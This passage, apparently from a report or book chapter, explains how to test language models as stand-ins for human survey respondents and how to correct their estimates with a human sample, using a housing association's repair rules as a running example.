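Three agents are also too few to represent most populations. If each agent always makes the same choice in a given game, the predicted share making any particular choice can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The fitted scores don't correspond to recognizable kinds of people either. One of the three agents had the maximum score for both self-interest and equality.

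*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) took the preferences from people's earlier behaviour instead of searching for them. One language model read the records of past experiments and scored each participant on traits from the research literature, and another used those scores to simulate new players. The experiments covered contributions to a shared fund, three-way bargaining and requests for money. Within each kind of game, a profile with only the most useful trait predicted the spread of choices under new rules better than general-purpose personas or no profile. Adding more traits brought no clear benefit.

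Profiles from one kind of game helped much less with another, and sometimes made the predictions worse than no profile did. Agents that predict how strangers split a few dollars may therefore be little help in predicting how people would allocate kidneys or public housing.

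## Testing a proxy against a human population

A housing agency has to test a model against its own tenants, on its own kind of question, because it can't rely on the model's record elsewhere. It should first define the target population and decide what it will use the answers for. Then it should sample people from that population, ask them and the model identical questions, and decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results.

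### Purpose, sample and pass mark

Which errors matter depends on what the proxy is used for. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) distinguish three standards for simulated answers. Predictive validity, like pointwise agreement, is about matching each individual's answers, and distributional validity, like distributional agreement, is about matching the spread of answers. Substantive validity means that analysing the simulated data leads to the same findings, such as differences between age groups or countries. An agent that votes on a tenant's behalf needs predictive validity, a forecast of how many tenants will object needs distributional validity, and a study of which groups object needs substantive validity.

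D'Ecclesiis and colleagues applied all three standards to four models, giving them the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 European Union survey on artificial intelligence at work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' answers with the smallest errors, but other models sometimes matched the spread of real answers more closely. Conventional statistical models trained on the survey predicted individuals' answers better than any of the four, but their predictions varied much less than the real answers. The researchers chose not to combine the three standards into one score because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide such trade-offs.

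The polling company Gallup has adopted a similar policy. It interviewed about 1,000 members of its panel in depth, built an agent from each interview, and is comparing the agents with people at the level of the respondent, the survey and the population. It will consider wider uses only where the agents prove accurate and clearly fit the purpose.

The human sample has to represent the target population and consist of real people. In surveys that anyone can join online, some respondents may be programs. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, describes a hypothetical person who earns 30,000 dollars a month by running five automated accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day for a dollar apiece. On Pew's own panel, where each member has a single account and gets few surveys, a cheat could earn about 22 dollars. If language models wrote some of the responses in the human sample,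 a test will partly measure how well one model agrees with another.

The people and the model need the same role, facts and answer options. It also helps if outsiders choose the questions. Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, put them to 2,000 American adults and had a model predict each person's answers from their demographic details. The simulated answers failed to reproduce the human patterns on political and non-political questions alike. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but taking questions from outsiders made it harder for the company to pick ones that suited it.

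### What to measure

Four measurements cover most uses:

- **Averages.** How far is the simulated average, or the simulated percentage, from the human one?
- **Spread.** On a rating scale, the tester can compare standard deviations. For a choice among fixed answers, a simple measure is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages. If people split 45/35/15/5 and the model splits 60/35/4/1, the differences are 15, 0, 11 and 4, and the measure is 15 points. That is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human split.
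- **Subgroup gaps.** If tenants with children differ from other tenants by 10 points, does the model show a gap of about the same size?
- **Scenario effects.** How much do answers change when one detail of the case changes, such as how long a household has waited?

Differences between subgroups need a separate check. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with American survey respondents and with people in 63 countries. The models matched overall distributions reasonably well but greatly overstated how strongly demographic traits predict answers. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but about 67% in the most extreme model. In a practical task, choosing which group to target, the models inflated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and the choice would have been wrong in 50 to 72% of cases.

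Pew's own test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues conclude that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and make especially large errors about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal.

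Models do not always exaggerate differences between groups. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) switched a simulated employee between manager and non-manager and changed nothing else. This moved 37 models' answers about work by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Models may stereotype people more by political identity than by job grade. Either way, accuracy about group differences on one subject is little reason to expect it on another.

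Testers should also report results separately for questions on which people mostly agree and questions on which they are divided, because overall scores can hide poor performance on the contested ones. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on 80 questions and 55 to 45 on the other 20, and a model gives the majority's answer every time. The model matches the majority on every question, and its error in the percentages averages 13 points. But that error is 5 points on the first 80 questions and 45 points on the contested 20. Testers should decide in advance what counts as contested, for example any question on which no answer gets 70%.

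### The human ceiling and the simple baseline

A score means little until the tester knows how well people and a simple method without a language model would do on the same test.

When the aim is to predict individuals, the usual human ceiling is the rate at which people repeat their own answers. In the study by Park and colleagues, participants matched 79.5% of their own survey answers two weeks later, and the best-informed copies matched 72.8%. Dividing one figure by the other gives 92%, which sounds excellent. But giving everyone the most common answer matched 59.3%, which by the same calculation is 75%. A more informative figure is how much of the distance between baseline and ceiling the model covers:

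(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

The copies with only demographic details matched 60.4%. They score 76% on the first measure and 5% on the second.

People's consistency with themselves is a benchmark for a model's score, but a score above it isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a tenant, asked repeatedly, would call a decision fair 80% of the time. Two of her answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a model that always predicts "fair" is right 80% of the time.

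When the aim is to predict percentages or averages, sampling error limits how well a model can be tested. The tester can split the human sample at random into two halves and see how well one half predicts the other. If the halves barely agree on some quantity, the tester needs more people before any model can be meaningfully tested on it.

The audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used both comparisons. It drew on 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 questions about work, engagement and organisational change. Each of the 37 models received profiles of 100 of these employees, each giving up to 11 facts such as age, education and job grade, and filled in the questionnaire for each employee. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combines five parts: how often each answer occurred (25%), how answers to different questions went together (25%), how consistently the questions on one topic measured the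 same thing (20%), how far attitudes to change affected performance through engagement (20%), and differences between groups (10%).

The baseline was a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that estimates how often people gave each answer and which answers tended to go together, then generates artificial respondents at random from those patterns. It does not use the meaning of the questions. The researchers fitted it only to the answers of the other 163 employees.

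| | Total | Frequency of answers | Links between answers | Consistency | Effect through engagement | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Copula fitted to other people | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Real answers of 53 held-out people | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

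The 0.89 is a sampling ceiling. Nobody answered twice, and the researchers compared the 100 people's original answers with those of all 263. This figure is somewhat too high because the 263 include the 100. The researchers also compared the held-out people with everyone else, but that ceiling is probably too low because there were only 53 of them. The best model comes close to this lower ceiling.

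The columns are more useful than the totals. MiniMax M3 was far worse than the copula at reproducing how often people gave each answer, the first column, which matters most to someone who wants to know how a population divides. It made up for this by matching the effect through engagement almost exactly, more closely than the real subsample did. Different weights would put the model clearly ahead of the copula. In a separate check, a simple classifier could nearly always tell any model's respondents from real ones, but it couldn't tell the copula's from real ones at all.

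Language models could still be useful for questions that nobody has answered. The copula needed 163 people's answers to the same 68 questions, while the models had only profiles. Chen and colleagues gave their baselines a similar advantage. One was a lookup table of what real people with the same demographic traits usually answer. No model beat the strongest baseline at predicting individuals, and on questions about values, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Once people have answered a question, simple statistics predict other people's answers at least as well as these models do. For unanswered questions, the fair baseline is a method that can also handle them.

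### Effects that people don't show

Many evaluations test whether a model reproduces the findings of published experiments. In the largest one that Hullman and colleagues review, Cui and colleagues reran 156 randomly chosen psychology and management studies with language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none.

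Counting only the successes hides this, because a model that always reports an effect would score 100%. Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes to a scenario, and 50 of them really affect people. At the rates above, the model would flag about 40 of the real effects and about 41 that don't exist. About half of the flagged effects would be real, which is what the researcher would have guessed without the model.

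This is the worst case, since both figures are maximums and may come from different models. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that people are indifferent, because a small human study can miss a real effect. Significance is also misleading when a large simulated sample makes a trivial difference significant. Comparing effect sizes is better, but models' estimates of them are also known to be biased. Hullman and colleagues describe a second set of 70 survey experiments, by Hewitt and colleagues. The models' estimates correlated with the human effects at roughly 0.85 in one set and 0.5 in the other, but were too large in both.

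In the Lithuanian audit, the simulated employees also showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the real employees showed none. A regression trained on the simulated employees predicted the real ones less accurately than guessing the average would have. So a test of fairness judgements should include some changes that probably don't affect people's judgements, and should count a large change in the model's judgements as an error.

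### Memory, wording and the choice of a winner

With any published survey, a model may pass because it has memorized the results. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked their models to recite the questionnaire and found that they could reproduce at most 4.7% of the items word for word, with no link between recitation and score. That is reassuring for this questionnaire, but a model can absorb a study's findings without being able to recite its questions, so tests on old data can't fully rule out memorization.

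Wording is an easier problem to handle because the tester can measure its effect. In the audit, asking the same questions in English instead of Lithuanian moved the average answer by 0.26 points, five times as much as repeating the run did. Rewriting the profile as a paragraph, with two facts left out, changed the ranking of the models considerably (the two rankings correlated at 0.51). A tester should write several reasonable versions of the prompt, report the range of scores, and count the model as passing only if it passes with every version.

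A tester should not try many versions of a proxy and report only the best score, because chance will inflate it. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, and each would match 60% of people's answers in the long run. On a test with 100 answers, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. Real prompts share some of their errors, which reduces the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the best of many models inflates the score in the same way. In the audit, the best of 37 models scored 0.81, but the average was about 0.70, and a user who had picked a model beforehand should have expected a score closer to the average. Averaging all the models' answers produced a score of 0.56, lower than any single model's, because it removed the differences between people.

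The remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and test it on another, as Manning and Horton did when they tested their fitted agents on new games.

A passing result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Providers change and withdraw models on their own schedule. Before the audit was over, four of its models had become unavailable for a follow-up run because providers had retired them or restricted access. A newer model needs its own test because it may be a worse proxy. In the pirate and kidney studies, some of the strongest models were further from people's judgements than weaker ones, and Chen and colleagues found that larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. Users who can run an open-weight model on their own computers avoid part of this problem by keeping the version they tested.

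### Predictions made before anyone had answered

The strictest protection against both memory and selection is to publish the model's predictions before the human data exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using a yearly survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They simulated each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. On 8 July 2026, before the next round began, they registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions, along with the tests and thresholds, and 1,161 residents then answered.

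The purpose was to help researchers decide which questions to include in a survey, so the test was whether the model correctly ranked the questions by average answer, amount of disagreement, and the gap between certain groups. The table gives rank correlations.

| Questions ranked by | Model against people | One half of the people against the other | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | yes |
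| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 | no |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 | yes |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 | yes |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 | yes |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | no |

This is the best evidence so far that a model can predict answers to questions nobody has been asked. Two statistical baselines built from the 2025 answers scored only 0.22 and 0.19 at ranking the average answers, so the model improved on them considerably. The split-half column helps explain the failures. Conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly practical questions that even two halves of the human sample ranked the differences differently. The human ranking for variance was very stable, but the model got it wrong. Its simulated residents also agreed with one another too much,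 with an average variance of 0.06 against 0.10 for people. Training the model on answers from an earlier round raised the correlation for variance to about 0.44, which was enough to pass, although the variance itself was still too low.

The pass mark was low. It required only a correlation significantly above zero, which with 22 questions means about 0.36 at the 5% level. That is enough for a researcher who wants to discard weak questions, since a rough order is better than none, but not for someone who needs the percentages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the averages was 0.06, but eight of the 22 were off by more than 0.10. For example, the model predicted that residents would walk a few times a week, but they reported walking a few times a month.

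Elections allow the same kind of test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data with the results of 14 races. The synthetic data's typical error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Fourteen races is a small sample, and the company's commercial interest is a concern here too, but this is the right kind of comparison because it tests synthetic data against a real outcome and against a method that a user could have chosen instead.

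### A test plan for a repairs rule

Suppose a housing association has more repair requests than its staff can handle. It drafts a rule that ranks non-emergency repairs by points, based on how serious the defect is, how many weeks the tenant has waited, and whether a young child or a seriously ill person lives in the home. Managers expect to adjust the points often and want a language model to predict how tenants would judge each change.

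1. **Purpose and population.** The model will estimate what percentage of the association's adult tenants would favour each household in a new case. It won't rank any real repairs. Since the association needs percentages rather than predictions about individuals, it doesn't have to ask anyone twice.

2. **Cases.** Staff and a tenants' group write 24 cases, each with two households and one free appointment. In one, a family with a baby has had mould in a bedroom for three weeks, and a retired man has had a broken kitchen window for eleven. The possible answers are the first household, the second household, "draw lots" and "I can't decide". Some cases differ from another in a single detail. In a few, that detail is one that should hardly matter, such as whether the tenant reported the fault by phone or online.

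3. **First round.** The association draws tenants at random from its register and follows up by phone, on paper and through interpreters until 300 have judged the first 12 cases. Staff can try as many prompts as they like on these answers. They also fit a simple regression that predicts the percentages from the differences in seriousness, waiting time and household type.

4. **Predictions.** Staff fix the model version, the main prompt and three alternative wordings. They lodge the model's and the regression's predictions for the other 12 cases with someone outside the team.

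5. **Second round.** A fresh random sample of 300 tenants judges those 12 cases. When a case splits evenly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/300), or 5.7 points. Even a perfect forecast would seem to miss by about 2 points on average.

6. **Pass mark.** The model's average error must be at most 6 points and smaller than the regression's, both on cases where at least 70% of tenants agree and on contested ones, with every wording. It must also get the direction right for any detail that shifts tenants' answers by 15 points or more, and shift by less than 10 points where tenants barely react. If 100 of the 300 tenants have children, the gap between them and the rest has a margin of 12 points in a single case. The association therefore judges subgroup gaps over all 12 cases together, and allows the model an average error of 10 points.

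Imagine that tenants agree on seven of the 12 cases and divide on five, and the average errors are as follows:

| | Model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Seven agreed cases | 4 | 5 |
| Five contested cases | 13 | 8 |
| All 12 cases | 7.8 | 6.3 |

The model fails the test because its estimates are off by 13 points on cases where tenants disagree, which are the cases that would bring complaints. It is more accurate than the regression where tenants agree. The regression's error on contested cases also exceeds the 6-point limit, so the association can't forecast those cases with either method. It can use the regression for rough comparisons, or use the tenants' answers to correct the model's estimates, as the next section explains. It should ask the tenants before it changes how many weeks of waiting outweigh a child in the home.

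## Correcting model judgements with a human sample

A model that fails a test like the housing association's may still be useful. If some tenants answer the new question themselves, the association can compare their answers with the model's predictions to measure the model's error, then remove that error from its estimate. *Statistical calibration* means using a sample of human answers to correct an estimate based on model answers to the same question.

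### Why a good record isn't enough

Researchers often show that a model matched people on some questions and then use it alone on similar ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that past agreement, however close, can't guarantee an unbiased answer to a new question. They draw on *Large Language Models* (Ludwig and colleagues, 2024), which works out when a model's answers can safely replace human ones.

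One condition is that the model's training text contains no questions of the kind under study, so that memorization can't inflate its track record. Researchers usually can't check this, because developers of the strongest models rarely publish their training text.

The other condition is that the model's errors cancel out in whatever the researcher wants to estimate. For a percentage, overestimates and underestimates have to balance. For a comparison between two groups, the average error has to be the same in both. Even an accurate model can fail this condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly, yet a regression based on its labels was off by roughly 30%, and the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher would need the human answers that the model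 was supposed to replace in order to know that the errors cancel on a new question.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) offers a partial solution, which is to use the model's past errors to widen the margin around its new estimate. The method assumes that the new question is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means that its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. Suppose a model's worst miss on 19 past questions was 29 percentage points. If the new question is exchangeable with those, there is a 95% chance that the model will miss by no more than 29 points. If it predicts that 90% of tenants will object, the 95% range is therefore 61% to 100%. That range is valid but too wide to be very informative, and the assumption would fail for a rule unlike any that tenants have judged before.

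### Adding the average gap

Asking people the new question removes the need to rely on the model's record. Suppose the housing association has basic details of all its tenants, such as age, household type and length of tenancy. It draws 200 tenants at random and asks whether a proposed rule is unfair. A model predicts the answer of each of these 200 and of 10,000 other tenants. The simplest corrected estimate is:

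model's average over the 10,000 + average of (human answer − model's prediction) over the 200

The model predicts that 90% of the 10,000 people would call the rule unfair. It predicts 88% for the 200 people who were asked, but only 61% of them called the rule unfair. The model therefore overestimates by 88 − 61 = 27 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 90 − 27 = 63%.

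This works because the model's error cancels out on average. Let *F* be the average the model would predict for the whole population, and *H* the average that people would really give. Over repeated samples, the first part of the formula averages *F* and the second averages *H* − *F*, so their sum averages *H*, however wrong *F* is.

The method is a form of *prediction-powered inference*, and survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". It rests on a few assumptions:

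- The people who answer are a random sample of the same population as the larger set, or the researcher can reweight them to match it.
- The model gets the same question, prompt and kind of personal details for both sets.
- Nobody has trained or tuned the model on the answers used for the correction.
- The sample is large enough to give a stable estimate of the average gap.

Without a correction, the size of the simulated sample is misleading. If the association treated the 10,000 predictions as real answers, it would report 90% with a margin of error of 0.6 points. The 200 tenants' answers alone give 61% with a margin of 6.8 points. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, warn that a large number of simulated answers can look precise but be systematically biased.

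The same calculation can estimate the spread of views, since the percentage choosing each answer is an average. If there are four possible answers, the association corrects all four percentages. The corrections add up to zero, so the percentages still total 100%.

### Weighting the model by its usefulness

The corrected estimate is 63% rather than 61% because the model predicted a slightly lower rate of objection among the 200 sampled tenants than among the rest. Adding two points makes sense if the model's predictions are informative, because the random sample then probably included too few objectors, but if the predictions are mostly noise, the adjustment is too.

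A more flexible estimator gives the model a weight, λ (lambda):

human average + λ × (model's average over the 10,000 − model's average over the 200)

Here the estimate is 61 + 2λ. Setting the weight λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, so the association can choose the one that gives the most precise result.

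Let σ*ʏ* be the standard deviation of people's answers, σ*ғ* that of the model's predictions, and *r* the correlation between the two across individuals. When the simulated set is very large, the variance of the estimate is:

(σ*ʏ*² − 2λ*r*σ*ʏ*σ*ғ* + λ²σ*ғ*²) / *n*

The variance is smallest when λ = *r*σ*ʏ*/σ*ғ*, where it equals σ*ʏ*²(1 − *r*²)/*n*. A human sample alone has a variance of σ*ʏ*²/*n*, so *n* human answers combined with the model are as precise as *n*/(1 − *r*²) human answers alone. Two hundred answers are equivalent to about 238 if *r* is 0.4 and 556 if *r* is 0.8. For a simulated set of limited size *N*, *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) divides the best weight by 1 + *n*/*N*. With 10,000 predictions, the two figures fall to 237 and 537.

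With λ = 1, the corrected estimate has a lower variance than one from the human sample alone only if *r* is greater than σ*ғ*/(2σ*ʏ*). When the model's predictions vary as much as people's answers do, this threshold is 0.5, and below it the corrected estimate has the higher variance.

The tenants' answers can show this directly. The model predicted that 24 of the 200 tenants would call the rule fair. The next table compares two models that both fit the percentages above, one that was right about 22 of those 24 tenants and one that was right about only 12.

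| | Right about 22 of 24 | Right about 12 of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with tenants' answers | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Simple correction | 63% | 63% |
| Human answers it is worth | 217 | 149 |
| Best weight, λ | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Weighted correction | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| Human answers it is worth | 237 | 201 |

With the weaker model, the simple correction throws away the equivalent of 51 interviews. The weighted version mostly ignores the model and loses nothing.

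Flattening also affects the gain. If a model predicts that every tenant will object, its predictions have no correlation with individual answers, and the corrected estimate is just the human average. If it predicts differences between tenants in the right direction but understates their size, the weight can rise above 1 to compensate.

Even the weighted version can lose precision in a small sample, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same few human answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed answers and an unlimited simulated set, the correlation between simulated and human answers must exceed 1/√(*n* − 2) to improve precision. This threshold is about 0.07 with 200 people and 0.24 with 20. They also found that using the same answers to set the weight and calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin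 too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but raises the two thresholds to about 0.10 and 0.35.

### Gains in real studies

The gains so far have mostly been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), the study closest to fairness judgements, treats people as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. According to Hullman and colleagues, it combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have given. For a simple average, a gain of that size would require a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions.

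In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used 100 human answers to correct predictions about Americans' diets, living standards and opinions of Supreme Court justices. They generated the predictions in four ways, and the uncorrected estimates missed the true figures by 35 to 86% on average, depending on the method. The simple correction greatly reduced these errors but was less precise than the 100 answers alone in all 12 combinations of method and question. In the worst case, the corrected estimate was only as precise as one from 27 human answers. The weighted correction improved precision in every combination, by 1 to 14%.

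They also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it. The average error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction.

Conventional statistical models may supplement a human sample better than language models do. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predicted 83 opinions and health measures from details such as age, education and income. They had the same details for more than three million other Americans. Statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size for overall averages by about 7 to 12%, while the best language models increased it by about 3%. Gains were usually smaller for differences between demographic groups.

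Language models have the advantage of needing no earlier answers to the question. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real answers about as well as did those of a statistical model trained on data from 1,000 people. An agency with a new rule and no past data could therefore get some benefit from a language model straight away.

The language models in both studies were fairly small, and stronger ones may predict better. The potential gain also depends on the subject. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), model predictions improved precision in one setting as much as adding nearly 50% more participants would have. The gain may be smaller for fairness judgements, because people with similar backgrounds disagree and some change their answers when asked again.

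Some questions need more human answers than others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, use past surveys to predict which new questions will have model answers that are hardest to correct, so that researchers can collect more human answers to those questions. A housing association might need few human answers about repairing a broken boiler, but many about whether having a child should count for more than a long time on the waiting list.

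### How many respondents a model is worth

Another way to value a model is by the number of randomly chosen people whose average answer would estimate public opinion equally well. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, calculate this number by dividing the variance of a single person's answer by the model's mean squared error. Suppose 60% of people call a rule unfair. One person's answer, coded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the model's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, its mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01, and the model is worth 0.24 / 0.01 = 24 people.

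Bang and colleagues asked 16 models what percentage of people would choose each answer to survey questions. The models were worth between 6 and 23 people on 961 questions from older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on 250 poll questions that people answered after the models' training ended. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best on both sets. The newer polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. In three older survey collections that covered populations with less online presence, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 people.

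Using more models hardly helped, because they made largely the same mistakes. All 16 together were worth 25 people on the older surveys, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best model was off in the same direction 93% of the time.

These values are averages over many questions. The best model was worth more than 23 people on three quarters of the questions, but the tenth of questions with the largest errors accounted for half of its total squared error. In the housing example, the model predicted 90% when the true figure was probably near 63%. A model that usually missed by that much would be worth about three people.

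Bang and colleagues suggest treating a model's prediction as extra respondents, as many as the model is worth. With the association's 200 tenants at 61% and a model worth 23 people at 90%, the pooled estimate is (200 × 61 + 23 × 90)/223, or 64%. Pooling like this reduces the average error across many questions, but on this question it moves the estimate towards the model's mistake. The correction described earlier avoids that because it measures the model's error on the question itself.

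Models also became more useful when the prompt included real answers. With the results of half of a survey's questions in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the other half about as accurately as a sample of 50 people, up from 31 without those results. But with a budget for 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with the model's was more accurate than asking 100 people half the questions and having the model predict the rest.

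### Limits of a corrected average

The correction holds only for the population that was sampled. If the 200 tenants all answered online, the result describes tenants who answer online surveys, even if the model also predicts answers for everyone else. Wei and Zhu stress that the method doesn't remove the bias caused by missing people who refuse to take part or whom the survey never reaches. A correction measured in one city, or for last year's rule, may also be wrong for another city or a different rule.

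Each subgroup also needs its own human answers. Suppose half of the tenants have children, and the model overestimates objections by 7 points among them and by 47 points among the others. Subtracting the average of 27 points from both groups' estimates gives the right total but leaves each group's figure wrong by 20 points. Krsteski and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied one overall correction to estimates of how much people eat. The error fell in six of the seven groups they examined, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. Correcting each group separately requires enough people in each. With only 30 tenants from a group, the margin of error is about 17 points.

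Bang and colleagues found a cheaper approach that works well on average. They gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real overall result of each question in a weekly American poll and asked it to estimate the answers of 20 demographic and political groups. Its estimates were as accurate as polling 163 members of the group, compared with 27 when it didn't have the overall result. Adding the model's predicted difference between the group and everyone else to the real overall figure was as accurate as polling 116. This works when the model makes a similar error for the group and for the whole population, as it usually did in these polls. It doesn't work in the example of tenants with children, and researchers could only discover that by asking those tenants.

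Correcting the average also doesn't make the individual answers trustworthy. After the correction, 9,000 of the 10,000 simulated tenants still call the rule unfair, although only about 6,300 of the real ones would. At least 2,700 predictions are wrong, and the correction doesn't show which ones. The association therefore can't use individual predictions to decide whom to visit, to quote typical objections or to cast votes on tenants' behalf.

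Finally, the association may not need the model. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human answers to measure the model's bias would be just as happy with those answers alone. At a correlation of 0.4, the model adds the equivalent of 38 interviews to the original 200. That is worth having when each interview is expensive, such as when people need an interpreter or a home visit. For a short online survey, asking 38 more people would probably be simpler.

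### Predicting views and giving people a say

Even a perfect prediction of people's views would not give them a say in the decision. Someone who takes part in a consultation can reject the options on offer, raise a problem nobody had thought of, persuade others, change their own mind, and hold the organization to its promises. A simulated tenant who chooses between two households does none of this for a real tenant. Few people would accept cancelling an election because the polls had become accurate, and the same reasoning applies to a rule that decides who waits for a repair.

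Krsteski and colleagues argue that people should keep meaningful control over their survey responses, and they warn against concentrating power in technology companies. They also point out that a correction based on too few or unrepresentative answers can move estimates towards the majority's pattern and misrepresent minorities. The forecast could then be wrong about the views of the people who have most reason to want a say.

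The main reply is that staff now make many decisions without consulting anyone. Those who adjust a points system several times a year usually rely on their own sense of what tenants will accept. An estimate corrected with 200 tenants' answers improves on that, and could lead staff to drop an unpopular change before it does harm. If the estimate shows that tenants are deeply divided, it could also give managers a reason to hold a full consultation.

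This reply is convincing only if tenants would otherwise not be consulted at all. If an organization already holds tenants' meetings, replacing the meetings with forecasts would take something away from tenants, and the lower cost of forecasts makes that tempting. The reply also overstates the model's contribution, since most of the improvement over guesswork comes from asking 200 randomly chosen tenants, including some who never attend meetings. Once the association has contacted them, it can also ask what they would change about the rule and tell them how it used their answers.
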